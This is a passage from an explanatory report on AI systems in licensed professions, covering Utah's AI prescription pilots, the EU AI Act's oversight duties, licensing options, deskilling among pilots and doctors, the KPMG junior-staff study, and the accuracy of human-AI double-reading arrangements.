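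The trial was still in its first phase in August 2026. By October the state had added pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August, and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new work includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The Utah Department of Commerce has waived some licensing enforcement for Legion, but not the company's liability to patients who are harmed.

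### A federal bill and an English law firm

The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as a medical device and the state where it is used permitted it. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, points out that the bill does not explain who would be liable for a wrong prescription or how people would stay involved.

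The bill had not become law when Workman wrote in February 2026, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer still described prescribing as limited to licensed professionals under state and federal law. The FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot by July. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

England took a more cautious route. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It needed authorisation because conducting litigation is one of the few legal activities that English law reserves for authorised people.

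The regulator did not waive any professional duties. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces, and the client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. Small debt claims follow a fairly standard course, so the approval is weak evidence that a similar firm could safely handle a custody dispute.

### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

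The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not generally reserve decisions to licensed people. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

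The Act covers decisions that a practitioner cannot control. A radiologist can't redesign the software, but the supplier can, and the hospital can provide training. A regulator could also cite the word "support" in the Act to challenge an impossible caseload, although the Act doesn't specify a number of cases or minutes.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who receives public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. The duties will not cover many professional tools, such as software that helps a solicitor draft a contract or a surveyor price a house, because these are not usually high-risk under the Act.

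Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from flawed suggestions.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and concluded that most of them assign people oversight duties they cannot perform. Larger staffs and better training would not resolve his objection.

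Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but then expect the same staff to notice when it is wrong. This can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Green cites police in London who judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which has led to more detention and to harsher treatment of Black defendants than of white defendants with the same risk score.

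Green then argues that a useless check does harm, because it makes people comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a program that scored offenders' risk of committing further crimes. The court still let judges consider the scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that the scores are pointless unless they change some sentences, and that if they do, they need to be good enough to justify those changes.

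Requiring a human check also gives others someone to blame when the system fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial-recognition match, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it is accurate and suits the decision. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the justification was approved. Green does not want to remove people and let the algorithms run on their own.

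The algorithm's role would depend on its quality and on how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely alone, while people would keep control of decisions that require weighing conflicting aims in an individual case. Utah's officials and doctors are having a similar argument. The state calls renewals routine and guideline-based, while the medical board believes each one needs clinical judgement. Utah required a safety plan before the trial, but Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state should also have demanded data on refills before the launch.

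Some of Green's own evidence suggests that how well human oversight works depends on working conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that screened reports of neglect. Experiments have also found that people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Green accepts that how far oversight can improve is an open question.

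A licensed person can also find out information the system lacks. A physician who calls a patient on blood thinners may learn about a new stomach pain the patient never mentioned to the chatbot. Approving the system before use cannot replace that call, because approval is based on how the system performed in past tests, and the next patient may be unlike anyone in those tests.

This is a good defence of reserving decisions to licensed people when the reviewer has time to think and can gather new evidence, but not when the reviewer spends 1.2 seconds on a case without opening the file. Institutions that rely on human review should still have to show that their own reviewers catch mistakes, which is Green's most practical demand.

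### What a licence should certify

The public takes a licence as evidence that its holder has an ability most people lack. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that licences are losing this meaning because AI systems now produce "competent-looking judgment", such as diagnoses, contract reviews and audit opinions, at almost no cost. This departs from economists' earlier view that AI lowered the cost of prediction but left judgement scarce. The law still requires a licensed signature, but the signature no longer shows that the judgement came from the person who signed. Clients may also keep paying prices that reflect the limited number of licence holders, even though the work has become much cheaper to produce.

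Lovén suggests several replacements. A narrower licence could certify that someone can use a particular AI system for a particular task, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. The licence holder could be strictly liable for everything they sign, even if they were careful. Or regulators could audit the whole process by which people and software reach a decision.

The argument's weak point is the word "competent-looking". Lovén also thinks that verified work is becoming scarcer. A licence could certify that its holder is able to verify work, provided that deskilling has not eroded that ability since they qualified. A doctor's duties of confidentiality and loyalty to the patient do not depend on scarcity. Strict liability would encourage checking, but it would be unfair to a radiologist whose hospital allows 30 seconds per scan.

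Another approach is to license the AI itself. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical board includes this as a long-term possibility, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school and a supervised "digital residency". Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that some other states are legislating to reserve licences for humans.

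CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises an opinion piece that proposes instead regulating the companies that develop and deploy AI systems. These companies would have to test the systems' accuracy, disclose their limitations, provide human oversight, keep records and accept liability for foreseeable harm.

| What the state licenses | What the regulator can examine | Who loses if it goes wrong | Main weakness |
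|---|---|---|---|
| The practitioner | Training, conduct and individual decisions | The person who signed | Practitioners rarely control the software or their caseload |
| The workflow | The AI system, the reviewers and their caseload, tested together | Whoever holds the approval | A software update or a change in staffing may make the test out of date |
| The company that deploys the AI | Staffing, testing, records and insurance | The company | Fines may cost less than proper review, and no individual need have thought about the case |

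Garfield.Law combines two of these, since the regulator authorised the firm and can also discipline its solicitors. Licensing the workflow would add the most for a high-volume process. Cigna's doctors were already licensed, but their licences did not limit how many denials they could sign in a day. Approving the workflow could have set that limit before any claims arrived, and if the insurer had also needed a company licence, it would have risked losing it by exceeding the limit.

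## Training, examinations and practice without AI

Whether the state licenses a practitioner, a workflow or a company, somebody involved has to be able to recognise a bad answer. An entry examination tests this ability once at most. Regulators also set conditions for keeping a licence, but they designed most of these before practitioners could use an AI system to do their reasoning for them in a case or a training module.

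### What regulators check after admission

The most familiar condition is a number of training hours. Many American states, for example, require accountants to complete 120 hours every three years. An hour at a seminar counts whether or not the accountant paid attention. Kaplan (2026) describes continuing training as "often unverified" and wants regulators to replace much of it with recurring assessments. Kaplan sells professional examinations, so it would benefit, but the criticism is fair. Even well-spent hours may not be enough, since a 20-hour course did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial.

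British doctors must periodically renew their licences through a process called revalidation. It is based on appraisals that cover feedback from patients and colleagues, complaints, and the doctor's own reviews of their work. Some of those colleagues will have seen the doctor practise, but nobody has to watch the doctor reach a diagnosis, and a doctor who relies heavily on AI may still get excellent feedback.

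Some regulators set a minimum number of cases. American doctors who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 examinations every two years. This guards against losing skill, provided that the doctor does the reading. But the rule counts every examination, even if an AI system's marks were already on the screen when the doctor read it.

Of these methods, only reassessment requires practitioners to demonstrate their ability. The American Board of Internal Medicine, a private certifying body, lets physicians choose between a long examination every ten years and a set of questions every quarter. Both test knowledge, and physicians may look things up when answering the quarterly questions.

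| Method | What the regulator sees | Whether it shows unaided ability |
|---|---|---|
| Training hours | A certificate of attendance or the practitioner's own declaration | No |
| Revalidation | Appraisals, feedback and the practitioner's account of their work | Indirectly at best |
| Minimum case volume | A count of cases | Only if AI-assisted cases do not count |
| Written reassessment | Answers to questions | Yes, for knowledge, if candidates cannot use AI |
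| Simulator check | The practitioner doing the job | Yes, for the situations in the check |

Airline pilots are the main users of simulator checks. They have also worked alongside automation for much longer than doctors or lawyers have.

### How pilots practise flying by hand

Pilots usually control an airliner by hand only during take-off and landing. In a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to give pilots more practice at flying by hand. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA credited automation with making flying safer, but warned that continuous use could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something goes wrong. The alert does not establish that automation caused the increase in errors.

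The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain decides when, after considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The document advises airlines to avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

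An airline can ignore this advice, but it cannot ignore the rules on training and recent experience. It may not roster a pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Pilots also return to the simulator, typically every six to twelve months. The manoeuvres they must fly by hand in training include:

- slow flight, and recovery from a stall;
- flying without reliable airspeed readings;
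- recovery from a bounced landing or an extreme angle of flight;
- take-off and approach with a failed engine.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that many hand-flown exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's skill at anything else. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

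Limited evidence suggests that pilots retain manual flying skills better than cognitive ones. In a NASA study published in 2014, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Citing this study, the FAA tells pilots that such cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. This is a concern for lawyers and physicians, whose work relies mostly on cognitive skills.

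*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-funded study, compared how 24 pilots handled seven scenarios in a simulator. Eight had flown recently, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems work seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more fragile than planning or communicating. Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away was not the only cause of the decline. Because each group had only eight pilots, and two of the groups had stopped flying these aircraft altogether, the study is weak evidence about pilots who fly every week with the autopilot on.

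RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites an industry survey in which a significant number of pilots said their manual skills had declined.

A better test of the FAA's advice would compare pilots whose airlines encourage manual flying with pilots whose airlines discourage it. Europe has both. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, some operators require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Until someone makes that comparison, other professions can copy aviation's testing method with some confidence, but they can't learn from aviation how much practice is enough.

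### Switching the AI off in medicine and law

The European Society for Organ Transplantation has proposed something similar for transplant doctors, who make decisions such as whether to accept a donor organ for a particular patient. Its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. It does not specify how often doctors should do this or which cases would be suitable. The working group agreed the wording through repeated discussion, without a formal vote. Few AI tools have reached routine transplant care, so the proposal is a precaution rather than a response to a measured decline.

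El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, propose that hospitals schedule sessions in which trainees practise without any digital aids, and accept some inefficiency and risk because difficulty is part of learning. They acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling is limited.

When doctors practise without AI on real patients, the patients bear the risk. Suppose doctors perform 1,000 colonoscopies and switch the AI off for 100 of them. In the pooled trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so the doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. Suppose also that the AI breaks down during another 20 examinations, and that regular practice prevents a 6-point fall in unaided detection like the one in Poland. The practice would then let them find adenomas in about one more of those 20 patients. To make up for the other seven, they would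 also have to use their sharper skills to find adenomas in about seven more of the 880 patients examined with AI. This is possible, because a skilled doctor may notice what the AI misses, but the colonoscopy studies did not measure it.

Most adenomas never become cancer, so the harm is smaller than it may appear from these numbers. It is still hard to justify to the patients, who would have to consent to an examination without a tool that probably helps. The choice is easier for pilots, who can wait for a clear day and quiet airspace before flying by hand, with a colleague beside them and the autopilot available.

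Other kinds of work avoid much of the problem. A radiologist can read a stored scan unaided, then look at the AI's findings before signing the report, so the patient loses only a little time. A solicitor can draft advice alone and then ask an AI system to criticise it. Both can practise on old cases with known outcomes. This is harder with colonoscopy because the examination happens live, and the patient would have to come back if a later check found something.

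Law poses a different difficulty because few legal cases have a known right answer. An instructor can see whether a pilot recovered from a stall, but two experienced solicitors may disagree about whether a trainee's settlement advice was any good. Unaided practice in law therefore needs a supervisor who will read the work and argue about it. Unaided practice also costs money, and a client may reasonably refuse to pay for six hours of drafting that an AI system could have cut to one.

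Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that worry about deskilling becomes legitimate only when AI performs a whole medical task alone, which it does not yet do in their field, orthopaedics. For now, they say, reviewing AI suggestions can teach clinicians. They cite a study in which radiology residents who used an AI tool to score lung disease made fewer errors and agreed with one another more.

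Better scores with the tool do not show that the residents learned anything they could use without it. The AI in the Polish colonoscopy study also only assisted the doctors, yet it may have weakened their unaided detection. Oettl and colleagues are more convincing when they call never-skilling the greater long-term threat, because an experienced surgeon who once had a skill might recover it with practice. For trainees, occasionally switching the AI off may not be enough, and delaying its introduction may make more sense.

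### What 523 junior staff at KPMG did with AI

A practitioner who can work well alone may still work badly with an AI system. In a study published in Harvard Business Review on 23 July 2026, the University of Texas at Austin and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG tested 523 of KPMG's US staff who had worked there for less than 18 months. According to KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive*, experienced managers designed tasks like junior staff's client work, such as analysing financial information, identifying risks and recommending what to do. An AI agent completed each task alone. The staff then did the tasks with the same AI, and the researchers compared each person's report with the one the AI had produced alone.

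McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, the university's account, gives the results:

| Group | Share of staff | Result compared with AI alone | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amplifiers" | 50.1% | Better | Framed the problem, applied knowledge of the field and refined the output over several rounds |
| "Delegators" | 25.8% | About the same | Accepted the output with little scrutiny |
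| "Apprentices" | 24.1% | Worse | Criticised the output, but often over irrelevant issues or in the wrong direction |

About 126 people therefore made the AI's work worse by getting involved. They scored as high as the best group on critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy, and higher than the people who accepted the output. None of these measures clearly predicted who would beat the AI.

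A conventional test of knowledge and reasoning would probably have marked down the delegators and passed both the amplifiers and the apprentices, although the apprentices produced the worst work. Removing the knowledge test would not help, because somebody who knows no contract law cannot spot a bad clause. Kaplan suggests testing basic knowledge without AI and applied judgement with it. In medicine, for example, an examiner could score how a candidate handles an AI system's list of possible diagnoses.

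The second test would need to include some correct AI answers. If every answer contained a mistake, candidates would learn to object to everything, which is close to what the apprentices did. Examiners could give each candidate ten draft opinions, three of them flawed, and deduct marks for making a sound draft worse as well as for missing a flaw. They would also have to replace the drafts regularly, because newer models make different mistakes.

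KPMG advises employers to assess how people work as well as what they produce, and to have staff record why they accepted, changed or rejected an AI output. The delegators' reports, for example, were competent, so a manager who saw only the reports might never learn how little the delegators had added. But a chatbot can also write these explanations, so an examiner would do better to watch the work or question the candidate about it.

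In Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026), Peter Fields and Michaela Hardwick apply the study to English lawyers but warn that its findings may not transfer. The competence statement for solicitors requires critical thinking and reasoned decisions, and the one for barristers requires them to be self-aware and adaptable. But neither regulator yet provides a practical way to assess whether lawyers oversee AI-assisted work effectively.

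The study can't show that knowledge is unimportant. KPMG had already selected these people, so their abilities probably varied much less than those of the general population. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find that height hardly predicts who scores most. Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do* describes an experiment at a British financial technology firm, where participants had a wider range of expertise. With AI, marketers nearly matched professional writers at developing ideas for articles. Expertise still mattered for writing the articles, and the people furthest from the field gained little from AI at that stage.

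The study also does not show that working like an amplifier causes better results. The researchers grouped people by how well they did and then described how each group had worked, so a third factor, such as interest in the task, could explain both. A fair test would teach the amplifiers' methods to a random half of the staff and see whether that half improved. The published results compare people using AI with AI alone, not with the same people working unaided, so they contain no evidence about deskilling. All the participants were junior staff at one firm in one country. KPMG sells advice on combining human and AI workforces.

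### Who trains the next generation

KPMG still hires junior staff, so it can at least test them. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, considers what happens if firms stop hiring juniors, or hire them but have an AI system do the work they used to learn from.

In a hypothetical profession of 100 equal firms, each firm can save £50,000 by automating one junior's work. The junior then never becomes an expert, which eventually costs the profession £200,000 in shortages and uncaught errors. All 100 firms share that cost equally, so the firm that automated the work bears only £2,000 of it and gains £48,000 from its own decision. But if every firm does the same, each firm's share of the total cost is £200,000, leaving it £150,000 worse off.

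Lovett calls the shared pool of expertise a "cognitive commons", after Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders who ruin a common pasture because each gains by adding another animal. The economist Gary Becker described a milder version of the problem in 1964, when he pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for general skills because a competitor can hire the person they trained. Firms trained juniors anyway, partly because they needed someone to do the routine work and juniors learned by doing it, but AI removes that reason by doing the work instead.

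The damage would take years to appear. Today's experienced practitioners learned their work 5 to 20 years ago, so if firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, Lovett would expect a shortage between about 2030 and 2045. Until then, the market would look healthy because each firm could hire experts trained elsewhere.

Lovett does not think this outcome is inevitable, and draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that had shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements had in common, including clear boundaries on who could use the resource, monitoring, penalties that began small and grew, and a say for users in making the rules. Communities mostly developed their rules by local trial and error. Lovett suggests that professional associations could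 experiment in the same way and copy what works.

Licensed professions already have some of these features. A register defines who may practise, and disciplinary procedures provide graduated penalties. But regulators mostly monitor what practitioners do, not whether their employers are training enough successors.

The comparison with a fishery is weaker in other respects. Fishers can see a neighbour's catch and will suffer within a few seasons if the stock collapses, whereas a managing partner cannot easily see how a rival trains its juniors and may retire before the shortage arrives. An expert who changes firms also remains available to the profession, while a caught fish is lost to the stock. The danger is that experts will not be replaced, which Becker's economics can largely explain without treating expertise as a commons. Lovett's most useful addition is the point about routine work,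 because it explains why a problem that firms could tolerate for decades might now become serious.

Evidence that this is happening is early and mixed. Lovett cites an analysis of American payroll records that found a 16% relative decline between October 2022 and September 2025 in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. But a Danish study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI, and most professions show no measurable disruption to hiring. Lovett presents the loss of expertise across a profession as a prediction that later evidence could refute.

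Hiring figures may also fail to show the problem, because a firm could hire as many trainees as ever and still produce fewer experts if those trainees get less practice. McKinsey reports a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to reduce hiring. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn.

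The argument also assumes that AI will still need expert supervision in the 2030s. Lovett accepts that if AI became reliable enough to work alone, the main problem would be the displacement of workers. A profession that stopped training people because it expected AI to become that reliable would run short of experts if it was wrong, and replacing a generation of them takes a decade or more.

### Protected cases and shared funding

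Lovett offers several remedies as hypotheses to test. Firms could reserve some work for juniors to do without AI, or delay giving them AI until they had practised alone. Regulators could add AI-free assessments to continuing training. Governments could subsidise training or match what firms spend on it. Professional bodies could also offer a voluntary credential for people who have demonstrated unaided skill. Several of these have precedents, most of them older than the current AI systems:

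| Remedy | Closest existing practice | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Protected training cases | American trainees in general surgery must perform at least 850 major operations | A profession can enforce a minimum, but this one was not designed to preserve work without AI |
| Shared funding | Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, helps pay for hospital training; the UK charges large employers an apprenticeship levy | Shared funding can last for decades, but it does not ensure that trainees think unaided |
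| Tests without automation | Pilots' simulator checks | They reveal weaknesses, but familiar exercises may overstate skill |
| Simulated client work with AI | KPMG's training programme, which it launched in summer 2026 | Too new to show lasting effects, and it teaches people to work with AI, not without it |

KPMG's programme is the only one of these that responds directly to the new AI systems. It begins with a check of how each employee works with AI, then moves to coursework, simulations and practice on the job. McCombs School of Business reports that the firm is also changing its training for interns, starting with audit. This training may turn some apprentices into amplifiers, and KPMG has a reason to pay for it because the firm benefits while they stay. It has less reason to pay for slow practice without AI, since the benefits may go to their next employer.

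A regulator could require every trainee to complete, say, 50 cases without AI before qualifying. Firms that train people would then face the same cost for each trainee and could not undercut one another by skipping the practice. However, the rule would make trainees more expensive, and a firm could avoid the cost by hiring none. The practice would therefore probably need shared funding as well, with every firm paying into a fund and only those that train people drawing from it.

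## Independent opinions and second readers

Practitioners who trained without AI may still not use what they learned if an AI system's answer is already on the screen. Their employer can reduce this risk without modifying the software, by changing who gives an opinion first.

In AI-first work, the practitioner sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. In human-first work, the practitioner records an opinion, then sees the AI's answer and may revise it. In independent reading, the practitioner and the AI each assess the case without seeing the other's answer, and another person settles any disagreement.

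| Order of work | If the AI is wrong | If the practitioner is wrong | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The practitioner may accept the error without noticing it | The AI's answer may prevent the mistake | None |
| Human-first | The practitioner has an opinion to set against the error, but may abandon it | The practitioner may refuse to change a recorded opinion | Time to form an unaided opinion |
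| Independent | The answers differ, unless the practitioner made the same mistake | The answers differ, unless the AI made the same mistake | Time to form an unaided opinion, and a further reader for each disagreement |

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as recording their own decision first. They found that these steps can reduce overreliance on AI. People can still find it hard to give up an opinion they have recorded. Independent reading avoids this problem by giving the final say to somebody who has not yet taken a position.

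### Double reading in breast screening

European breast screening programmes normally have two readers for each mammogram, while American programmes normally have one. In Britain the readers are radiologists or other specially trained staff, and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader or a small group makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, because most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

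*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures the second reader's effect across 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to the discovery of 616 cancers. The second reader, who could not see the first reader's decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13% more cancers but also led to unnecessary tests for 530 women.

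A second opinion is worth less if the reader already knows the first one. The software in English breast screening centres can hide the first reader's opinion, showing only the word "Entered". In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined records for 1.1 million women and found that the second reader worked without seeing the first opinion in only about a third of cases. For women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a first reader's opinion to recall 69.8% of the time when it was hidden and 74.7% when it was visible. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, hiding the opinion made almost no difference.

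When two readers agree to recall a woman, the case usually skips arbitration. If the second reader agrees more often because they can see the first opinion, more women may be sent for tests that a third reader would have ruled out. Centres that hid the first opinion from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. However, the first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier opinion to see, so part of the difference must have another cause.

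Readers also defer more to some colleagues than to others. In the north-east of Scotland, second readers can choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) found that second readers agreed with the first opinion more often when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. The study found no harm to cancer detection, and it suggests that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing a senior colleague's opinion. A reader who defers to a senior colleague may well defer to a trusted AI system too, as many radiologists did in Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

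### A second person settles the disagreements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose an arrangement that resembles double reading with an AI system as one of the readers. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person judges the case independently and gives the final answer.

They tested the arrangement on 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had assessed skin lesions, endoscopists had assessed growths in the bowel, and members of the public had tried to spot false headlines, fake hotel reviews and doctored videos. The researchers took the answers people had given without AI, combined them in every possible pair and calculated what the arrangement would have decided, so nobody actually worked in it. They compared the results with the answers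 people gave when they had the AI's advice.

The arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points overall. However, more than 60% of the cases came from one dataset, in which members of the public predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Weighting the datasets equally gives an average gain of about 3.4 points. The gains for the four groups of doctors ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points, and two of these were small or uncertain enough that they could be due to chance.

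The method requires a second opinion whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This happened in 22% to 49% of cases in the paper's main results, although its detailed figures include a dataset in which expert endoscopists needed a second opinion in only 20%.

The study is not a clean test of the order of work, because some participants recorded an answer just before they saw the AI's, while others had the AI's answer from the start. A comparison limited to work in which the human always answered first might show a smaller or larger gain.

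When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did worse than AI advice, by about 12 points. The cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed show why:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| People with AI advice gave the right final answer | 34% | 80% |
| The second person gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People with AI advice mostly kept their own answer whether the AI was right or wrong, which helped them when it was wrong. When a second person is involved, that person must also be right, so a first person who is right cannot rely on standing firm. Cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too, so the second person was right less than half the time. Unlike in a group discussion, the first person also cannot explain what the AI overlooked.

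In 1,000 cases, these percentages would mean about 210 disagreements in which the AI was right and 130 in which it was wrong. Compared with AI advice, the arrangement would gain about 78 correct answers from the 210 and lose about 43 from the 130. It would gain more than it lost because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. With a much worse AI, it could lose more than it gained.

The second person's accuracy also matters. In the five datasets that recorded the same people's work with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. When the second person came from the top third, the arrangement beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and by 5.6 points for the strongest. It did slightly worse than AI advice when the second person came from the bottom third. A hospital that copied the arrangement should send disagreements to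 its best readers, even if a junior colleague is free.

The arrangement may also help against deskilling, because everybody forms an opinion without AI. Berger and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

### When two people and an AI beat the AI alone

Largely the same team worked out the accuracy of the arrangement mathematically in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is right. Assume that there are only two possible answers, that both people are equally accurate, and that everyone's errors are independent, so that one reader's mistake does not make another's more likely. The final answer is then right in three situations:

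- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability *h*²(1 − *a*).
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability *h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

The accuracy of the arrangement is the sum:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

Suppose a second person decides the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right in 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6% of cases, which is better than any of the three alone. The first person and the AI disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so each case needs 1.38 human readings on average. A majority vote of three people would be right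 78.4% of the time and need an average of 2.42 readings per case, even if the third person read only the cases where the first two disagreed.

Now suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 88.9%, which is better than before but worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the arrangement would produce 111 errors and the AI alone would produce 50.

The arrangement gives a different answer from the AI only when both people disagree with the AI. This corrects an error when the AI is wrong and both people are right, which has probability *h*²(1 − *a*). It creates an error when the AI is right and both people are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)²*a*. The arrangement therefore beats the AI alone only if

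*h*²(1 − *a*) > (1 − *h*)²*a*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)² gives

*a*/(1 − *a*) < (*h*/(1 − *h*))²

The left side is the AI's odds of being right, meaning its probability of being right divided by its probability of being wrong. The right side is the square of a person's odds. A person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3, which squared is about 5.4. The two people therefore improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, whose odds are 4, but make the result worse when the AI is right 95% of the time and its odds are 19.

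| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy above which the arrangement does worse than the AI alone |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

The first row comes close to one of the real datasets, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right only 51% of the time, and the AI 87%. By the formula, the arrangement would be right about 69% of the time. In some versions of the experiment, participants saw the AI's answer with its stated accuracy or an explanation. In three of these versions they did better than the arrangement would have, but worse than if they had always copied the AI.

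Accurate experts can improve on the results of an AI system that is better than they are, but they have less to add as the AI improves. The formula also applies only to questions with two answers, such as whether to recall a woman. A second doctor choosing among ten diagnoses could disagree with both the first doctor and the AI. For a surveyor's valuation, a firm would have to define when two figures "agree", such as when they differ by less than 5%.

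### Mistakes in common

Errors are rarely independent, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that people are still right 70% of the time on average and the AI 80%, but that 40% of the cases are hard:

| | Easy cases (60%) | Hard cases (40%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| AI | 95% | 57.5% | 80% |
| The arrangement | 98.1% | 43.6% | 76.3% |

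Here the arrangement is right 76.3% of the time, down from 82.6% with independent errors, although nobody's average accuracy has changed. It was more accurate than the AI before and is now less accurate. In about a quarter of the hard cases, the first person and the AI make the same mistake, so nobody asks for a second opinion. When they disagree on a hard case, the second person is more likely to be wrong than right.

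This seems to happen in practice. In the companion paper, Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement on six datasets, and it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. The AI that predicted rearrest was just an equation that used a defendant's age and number of previous crimes. It was only slightly more accurate than the members of the public who made the predictions, but including them still reduced accuracy.

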